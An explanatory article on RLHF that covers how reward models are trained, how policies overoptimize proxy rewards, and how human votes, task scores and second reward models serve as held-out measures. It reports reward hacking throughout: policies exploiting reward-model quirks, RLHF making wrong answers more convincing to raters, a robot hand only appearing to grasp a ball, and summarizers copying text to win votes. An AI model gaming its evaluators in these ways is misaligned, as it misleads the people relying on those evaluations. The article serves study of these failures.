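# Human preference and task performance as held-out measures in RLHF, and how each can be gamed

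## What RLHF maximizes and why success needs a separate measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as a readable summary or a tactful reply. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training on web text.

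RLHF maximizes a score that a second model computes as a stand-in for human judgment. A rising score therefore does not show on its own that responses have improved. To check, developers need a held-out measure of success, meaning one they did not use in training. The main candidates are fresh human votes, scores on tasks with checkable answers, and scores from another scoring model. Each of these can also be gamed, which here means that it rises without the improvement it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it.

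### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a pretrained model to answer questions by imitating good answers. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set this pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

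In a comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt x and a response y into a single number, r(x, y). Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

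Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The raters only said which of two responses they liked better, and adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so no particular score means "good" or "correct".

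The policy then generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this can push the policy into repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

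KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. For a single response, the usual estimate is the logarithm of the policy's probability for it minus the logarithm of the starting model's. If training makes a response ten times as likely as before, the estimate is about 2.3, and a β of 0.1 reduces the response's reward by 0.23.

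Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to get high-scoring responses, and it requires no further training. The developer draws n responses from a fixed model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger n selects more strongly for a high reward model score.

### Three quantities, and the gaps between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) introduces a notation for an experiment on whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The notation distinguishes three things that people often conflate.

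- **R\*** is what the developer wants, such as a program that really works. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive at scale.
- **R_human** is what a human evaluator approves, typically one person in a hurry.
- **R_train** is what training maximizes. It is also called the proxy reward, and it is usually the reward model's output.

A gap can open between R_train and R_human because the reward model predicts its raters' preferences imperfectly. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) notes that reward models often reach only 60–75% agreement with human choices they did not train on. Some of that shortfall is probably noise, since raters also disagree with one another. But training also steers the policy toward responses unlike any that the raters compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Lambert mentions policies that repeat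 rare tokens (words or word fragments) because reward-model training happened to give those tokens high scores. Anyone who reads such output will reject it, so this kind of gap is fairly easy to find by asking people.

The gap between R_human and R\* is harder to deal with. Raters overlook subtle errors, and Wen and colleagues point out that they tend to approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model learns the same weakness from those approvals. A policy that exploits it can raise both R_train and R_human while R\* stays the same, and more votes from similar raters will then falsely confirm that the policy has improved.

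A held-out measure can reveal a flaw in the reward model only if it does not share that flaw. Suppose the reward model and the human raters both favor long answers. Human votes will rise as answers lengthen, but scores on mathematics problems graded against an answer key will not, because the key ignores length. Those scores also would not fall if training made the explanations around the answers useless.

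Lambert and Calandra describe reward-model training, policy training and evaluation in RLHF as numerically decoupled, in that each has its own objective. Engineers commonly take a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving, but Lambert and Calandra stress that this link is an unproven assumption.

### What "held-out" can mean

Researchers use the term for at least three different arrangements, and the evidence they give differs a good deal in strength.

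The developer sets some prompts aside, runs the trained policy on them and scores the responses with the same reward model. This can reveal that a policy has only learned its training prompts, but it cannot reveal a fault in the reward model. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where the measure is sound but performance drops on new data, from overoptimization, where the policy does get better at the proxy but the proxy was never quite right. An overoptimized policy can therefore score very well on new prompts.

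One separate measure uses preference labels that come from the same kind of source but that the reward model was not trained on. The developer can collect fresh comparisons from similar raters, or split the existing comparisons and train a second reward model on the part withheld from the first. Either check can expose the quirks of one reward model, but not a mistake that this whole population of raters makes, because the held-out labels contain it too.

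Unit tests, an answer key or an expert with unlimited time can catch responses that persuade without being right, because none of them relies on a quick human impression. But tests and answer keys exist only for tasks with a checkable result, and they check only that result.

### A proxy that looks informative and still picks the worst response

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a model can produce only three responses to a prompt. Each response's proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data favor but that does not affect quality in use.

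| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the proxy looks good. It correctly ranks A above B, and the model almost never produces C. Across the starting model's outputs, the correlation between proxy and true quality is 0.88. In pairs of different responses drawn from this model, the proxy ranks the better one first 92% of the time. The average true quality of the model's responses is 0.743.

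The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward gives each response a probability proportional to its probability before training times e^(r/β). Gans calculates average quality at the two extremes, and the rows in between come from putting his numbers into that formula.

| Penalty weight β | Chance of A | Chance of C | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
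| 0.1 | 77% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The proxy reward rises in every row of the table. True quality also rises at first, as the policy shifts from B to A, but then falls sharply as the policy shifts to C. Because the proxy reward keeps rising when quality starts to fall, a developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. Average quality rises to 0.84 with four draws but falls to 0.47 with a hundred, because C then appears in 87% of batches and is selected whenever it appears.

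The example also shows why a proxy's accuracy on the starting model's outputs is weak evidence that it will stay accurate under optimization. The proxy misjudged a response that the starting model gave only one time in fifty, so the error barely lowered its accuracy, but optimization then made that response the normal one.

Scoring new prompts with the same proxy would not have caught this collapse if the same feature appears there. Human votes would have caught it if the reward model had picked up the spurious feature by accident. But according to Gans, the preference data themselves favor the feature. On that reading, the raters like C too, so they could well endorse the collapse in a new round of votes, and only a measure that does not depend on the feature would reveal it.

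### Goodhart's law and its formal version

This pattern is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Lambert traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to a 1996 essay by Hoskin.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its average value can never lower the average true reward. They proved that when the policy may be any mixture of behaviors, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, which makes it equivalent to the true reward. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy does each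 thing. If the proxy and the true reward use weights that differ in a way that affects the ranking, some small adjustment to the policy will raise one average and lower the other.

The result is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a proxy that can be hacked will not necessarily be hacked in training. The impossibility also does not hold when the choice is among a fixed, finite list of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is closer to what developers worry about. It applies only to proxies that initially correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. Gans's proxy is hackable even under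 this definition, since its correlation starts at 0.88 and maximizing it lowers quality from 0.743 to 0.4.

Human votes and task scores are also proxies for R\*, so the theorem applies to them once someone optimizes for them. Much of a held-out measure's value comes from no one having optimized for it yet.

### The candidate measures

Cost strongly influences which measure developers use. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgment costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy with little bias, and AI labels as biased with little noise. The table compares the three main candidates with expert review, the closest practical approximation of R\*.

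| Measure | Who judges | Cost | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference score | Raters or users who choose between responses | Roughly $1 to $10 or more per judgment with paid raters | What a reader notices: clarity, tone, usefulness, obvious errors | Errors that a hurried reader overlooks; features that only look like quality |
| Task score | An answer key, unit tests or another fixed check | Small per response, once someone has written the check | Whether the result passes the check | Whatever the check leaves out; tasks without a checkable answer |
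| Second reward model | A model that learned from human comparisons | Small per response, after the cost of labels and training | Quirks peculiar to the first reward model | Errors that both models took from their raters or share by design |
| Expert review without a time limit | Specialists, often several per response | The highest of the four | Subtle errors as well as general quality | Most of a model's output, because reviewers can read only a small sample |

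## A second reward model as the stand-in for truth

Finding the point where further optimization makes responses worse takes many measurements, and human raters make each one expensive. Telling a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 2,500 votes, which costs at least $2,500 for a single point on a curve at Lambert's estimate of $1 or more per judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted whole curves for many combinations of model size and training data, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they replaced the raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. Researchers call this a gold reward model, and much of what they know about the shape of overoptimization comes from experiments with one.

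### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used InstructGPT's prompts and models from the GPT-3 family. The procedure has five steps.

1. The starting policy produces pairs of responses to the same prompt.
2. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, scores both responses, and the higher score always wins. This gives 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers hold back 10% to check the proxies.
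3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn from the other 90,000.
4. The researchers optimize a policy against one proxy, through either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning (RL).
5. The gold model scores the resulting responses.

As optimization went on, the gold score typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

### Two fitted laws and where they peak

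Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and shift the scores so that the starting policy averages zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R then follows a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β d)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight in the previous section.) A large α means fast early gains, and a large β means that errors offset those gains sooner.

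The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For RL the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

In best-of-n sampling, n alone determines the distance. Rank the model's possible responses by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of n draws multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that factor, taken over the responses kept, is

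KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL of 4, which corresponds to about 147 draws.

| Draws (n) | KL | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With 60,000 draws, quality falls back to roughly what four draws gave. For RL, with invented coefficients of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.48, or a KL of about 20. In the real experiments, too, RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized.

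The best-of-n law has passed a fairly demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the prediction held. The RL law is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't use either law, because estimating α and β requires gold scores.

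### Luck and unfamiliar responses

Some of the gap between proxy and gold is ordinary selection luck. Suppose the proxy reward is true quality X plus an error Z, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with averages of zero. Responses with a proxy reward of s then have an average true quality of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and error have equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in quality, and responses that score 2 on the proxy have an average quality of 1. If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain is a gain in quality.

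Under these assumptions, quality lags behind the proxy score but never falls as that score rises. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall, so this simple kind of luck can't fully explain the result. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. On their interpretation, luck makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and unfamiliar responses produce most of β. This interpretation fits the curves, but no experiment separated the two causes.

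### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. In RL, α stayed nearly constant across reward model sizes while β shrank. Because β sits in an exponent, a small change in it can move the peak a lot. In the invented RL example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on unseen comparisons to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

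Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and saw no sign that the more capable policy exploited the reward model faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started higher and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The result on the KL penalty most challenges standard practice, because developers use the penalty to prevent overoptimization. In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. The penalty stopped the policy sooner, much as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

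### How far a given amount of data can carry a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The reasoning starts from a fact about normal distributions: the best of m independent draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, where σ is the standard deviation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the most a policy can do with them is to pick the best of those. A KL budget imposes a similar limit, since choosing the best of n responses costs about log n. Aouad and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, the gain cannot exceed

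σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons achieves a gain of the same order. Their practical advice is to let K grow in line with log M. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

If the gain were proportional to √(log M), raising M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M over that range. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 draws. Without label noise, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold score. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, the same formula explained about 95–96%.

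These fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. The researchers used the gold score to find the best n for each proxy, which a developer without a gold model could not do. They simulated RL by reweighting responses they had already sampled, without training any policies. They left human preferences and policy training to future work.

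### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

If the decline comes from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, a natural remedy is to train it on such responses. In iterated RLHF, developers train a policy, collect comparisons of its new responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) did this with human raters. It compared two policies whose reward models were trained on the same number of comparisons, and raters clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on data that included responses from later rounds.

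Gao and colleagues used their RL law to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same throughout, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so iteration adds β d log k. In the invented RL example, splitting the distance to the peak into four rounds would add 1.24 to a score of 0.90.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round. After the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL passed about 200, whereas after four rounds it stayed positive. But the gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

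The best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the pre-RL model each time. Continuing from the previous round's policy did worst, because an overoptimized policy rarely recovered. The formula from Gao and colleagues assumes that distances add up from one round to the next, which fits continuing from the last policy better than restarting. They did not settle how well that assumption holds in practice.

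### Two reward models from one set of human comparisons

The experiments with gold models simulate the raters, whereas Bai and colleagues trained both of their reward models on human comparisons. They split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored them with the second, using models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second reward model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust.

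The gap shows that the policy had learned to exploit something peculiar to the first reward model. The problem is probably larger than the gap indicates. Bai and colleagues called the test inconclusive because the two models might have "correlated robustness failures".

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured such correlations in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times on the preference data. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary unseen comparisons. The researchers then used one reward model to choose the best of n responses and the others to score its choices. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave these choices higher scores than models from other runs. A second reward model thus tends to overrate the same responses as a model that shares its pretraining. Bai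 and colleagues built both of their reward models on the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues think the split may understate reward hacking.

A second reward model can understate overoptimization if it was trained on the same preference data as the first. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their RL policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and also with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization.

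### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make the score harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. They combined the proxies' scores by taking either the lowest of the five or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy, or about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In RL, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

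Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons and got less encouraging results. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by ensembles from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, against 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. But some errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. In a dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after RL. Summaries doubled in length in one task, while in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and dropped numbers.

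The source of the labels could well explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, but it may not explain all of it, because they differ in other ways too. When a gold model supplies the labels, the proxies can only err by failing to predict the gold model, and averaging is good at removing those errors. If human raters supply the labels and slightly favor lists, every member of the ensemble learns to favor lists, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share.

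### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is cheap to query and gives the same answer every time, whereas human raters typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. The gold model's consistency makes such smooth curves possible, but it comes from simplifying the problem. In the notation of Wen and colleagues, the gold score serves as both R_human (what a hurried rater approves) and R\* (what the developer wants). The two are equal by construction, so no experiment of this kind can show a policy learning to exploit a gap between them. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, which is a failure of the raters, not the reward model.

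A gold model also makes mistakes, and the experiment treats them as truth. One prompt in the 2022 study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it selected an answer about a tornado that scored −0.34, which looks like overoptimization. With 30,000 draws, it selected an answer about a pothole that scored 0.55, so by the experiment's standard the pothole is a better answer than the sponge. One riddle doesn't undermine an average over many prompts, but it shows that a rise in the gold score can be a mistake by the gold model.

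Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran into this problem on a larger scale. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from votes on stories posted on Reddit, and it matched 79% of the vote-based labels on unseen stories. They used it to compare two kinds of proxy for training story-writing policies, one that gives a verdict immediately and one that reasons first. The immediate proxies produced the policy with the higher gold rating in seven of eight settings, although the reasoning proxies had predicted the gold labels more accurately.

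In one of those winning runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. The gold model compares two stories at a time, so it cannot penalize repetition across hundreds of them. With a different model as judge, the policies trained on immediate verdicts won only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. The gold model, proxies, policies and extra judge all came from the Qwen3 family, and Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences within the family could account for part of the measured advantage. The 79% agreement doesn't show that the gold model is reliable here, because it was measured on stories written by people, not on the output of an optimized policy.

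### A reward model that people check afterwards

A second reward model is easier to trust when its predictions are checked against real votes. Arena, which runs public leaderboards based on users' choices between two models' responses, introduced AutoEval on July 30, 2026, to give a new model a provisional rating before enough people have voted on it. A reward model trained on millions of past votes compares the new model's responses with those of other models on real user prompts. Arena then combines these simulated votes with the human votes on the other models and applies its usual ranking method.

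To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The rank correlation between its ratings and the eventual human ratings was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons, AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 rating points, and every time when it exceeded 15. When the gap was below 5 points, even the human votes could not separate the models.

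This is stronger evidence than agreement with a gold model, since people supplied the answers. However, it is evidence about popularity, and the reward model will share any errors that voters commonly make. The test used models whose developers had presumably not optimized against this reward model. A developer who trained a similar one on Arena's published votes and then selected for its score would be repeating step 4 of the 2022 experiment, and the correlation of 0.98 might not hold. Arena says that human preferences change, so the reward model needs recent votes to stay accurate. Arena labels AutoEval scores as such and updates them once enough human votes arrive.

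## Held-out human preference: how it is measured and what it has shown

Gold models and AutoEval approximate human votes, but developers can also collect real ones. A 60% win rate can mean different things depending on who voted, which prompts they saw and how carefully they checked the answers.

### From a prompt to a vote

A developer first needs prompts that the policy did not train on and a baseline to compare it with, such as the starting model, a rival model or human-written text. A win rate means little unless the baseline is known, since the same policy might win 90% of votes against a weak model and 45% against a strong one. The developer then hides the source of each response and randomizes the order, so that the win rate isn't biased by raters who prefer a brand or tend to pick the first answer.

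*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how people vote on Arena's site, which opened in 2023 under the same name as the paper. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Nobody tells visitors what makes an answer better or asks them to check the answers. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the rankings.

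### From votes to a rating

The simplest result is the win rate p, the share of votes that the policy wins. If n people vote independently, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 votes and a win rate near 50%, that is about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 3 points higher or lower. The uncertainty can be larger if a few people cast many of the votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the Arena votes in their main sample.

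To rank many models at once, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which also turns comparisons into reward scores in RLHF. Here each language model gets a single rating R, on a scale borrowed from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, or a 91% win rate, and a 50-point lead means a win rate of about 57%. The last column of the table below shows how many direct votes are needed for the expected win rate to be two standard errors above 50%.

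| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 19,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,800 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 780 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 200 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

Arena shows new and leading models more often than others and weights the votes to correct for this when it fits the ratings. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard and allows developers to test unreleased variants privately. With 1,000 votes against an evenly matched opponent, a model's rating has a standard error of about 11 points.

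Neighboring models on a leaderboard therefore often can't be told apart. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes an example leaderboard with 95% intervals. Under that rule, five of its models share second place, with ratings from 1075 to 1098.

Like reward scores, ratings are only relative, so a high rating doesn't mean that people found the answers good enough. "Both are bad" votes give some evidence about that, but voters' standards change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and within the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same voter identifiers, and neither measured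 changes in the prompts nor changes to the site explained the rise.

In 2024, when Arena collected most of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Voters had apparently become harder to please but still agreed on which model was better. A developer who tracks approval rates could mistake voters' higher standards for a decline in the model, but those standards have much less effect on comparisons with a fixed opponent.

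### Who the humans are

Papers and product announcements use "humans" for at least three groups, who vote for different reasons and with different amounts of care.

Trained labelers are paid, follow written instructions, and usually judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote. Their main incentive is to keep the job, so how they label depends a lot on what their employer checks. If the employer mostly rewards speed, they will look for shortcuts. If they have to agree with the researchers, they will learn the researchers' standards, including any mistaken ones.

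Volunteers on Arena get free use of the models, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers. The volunteers write their own prompts, so they know what they want, but they have little reason to verify an answer. They can also vote as often as they like, which leaves some room for manipulation.

Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of these votes by having graduate students judge 160 of the same comparisons without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students checked facts with tools such as a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison. Volunteers agreed with an individual student 73–83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to volunteers making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

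Those oversights may also make models look closer than they are. GPT-4-Turbo beat the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of the volunteers' votes, but in 87% and 89% of the two students' votes. On the rating scale, its lead is about 250 points by the volunteers' votes and 330 to 370 by the students'. The size of this effect is uncertain because the sample is small, but the volunteers also gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo than the students did.

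Some preference votes come from people using a product for their own work. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, occasionally asks users of its Playground service to compare two responses, and they can skip the question or opt out entirely. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes a product manager who says that participants are unpaid but get free access to leading models. These users should care whether an answer helps because they need it for their work. But checking two answers takes time, and the votes come only from people who chose not to skip.

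Such users can also have strong preferences about how a model works. In November 2025, Scale AI reported the surprising result that these users consistently ranked GPT-5 well below other models. It looked into thinking effort, task type and the evaluation setting as possible reasons. On a later version of Scale AI's leaderboard, the chat version of GPT-5.2 tied for first place while the medium-effort version came 11th. Each had more than 8,000 votes, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

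### Labelers who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. The researchers had earlier tried grades from 1 to 10, but the grades drifted as labelers adjusted to the changing policy.

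For the final evaluation, labelers compared summaries of 1,024 unseen Reddit posts and 1,024 unseen news articles, with three votes on each comparison. They preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

The policy had mostly learned to copy, although the preference results, taken at face value, showed it far surpassing human writers. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. A trivial method that copied the first three sentences beat the policy in 55% of the labelers' comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

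Copying did have the advantage of accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found 26 and 29 of the policy's to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But Ziegler and colleagues concluded that accuracy could not explain why labelers preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. They suspected that labelers were saving time by mainly checking for copying, which is easy to spot at a glance.

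Quality control was too slow to catch this, because the system retrained the reward model continuously as labels arrived. On Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed on the best of four summaries 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeler agreed 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix, but 46% according to its main text. Random picks would agree 25% of the time.

In the final evaluation, labelers voted on new summaries of new texts, shown in random order. But they came from the same pool and followed the same instructions as the labelers whose votes had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". It can confirm that the policy has learned to satisfy the labelers (R_human), but not that the labelers reward what the researchers care about (R\*).

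### The 2020 experiment: preference rises, then falls

Several of the same researchers then redesigned the process in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They again used models to summarize Reddit posts, this time GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They collected labels in large batches, which left time to check quality between rounds of training.

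New labelers went through paid training, in which they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers paid labelers by the hour regardless of output, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading the post, a labeler wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. The labeler then read the post and marked a preference between the summaries on a nine-point scale.

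On a set of comparisons between summaries from one model, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another (77% and 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error). On the comparisons behind the main results, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time.

Stiennon's labelers also differed from Ziegler's in rating simple copying poorly. Ziegler's had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human summary 97% of the time. The two teams filtered the posts differently, but Stiennon's labelers were better trained, which probably explains much of the reversal. On news articles, flaws in the human summaries partly explain why labelers sometimes preferred copying. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which their labelers strongly preferred the article's opening sentences. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key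 point, and in 10 it added information not in the article.

In the main result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The rate for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy was roughly 70%.

Its summaries were also longer, and raters often favor length. To separate the two effects, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model to the votes with a term for length:

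log-odds that A beats B = a_A − a_B + γ log(length of A / length of B)

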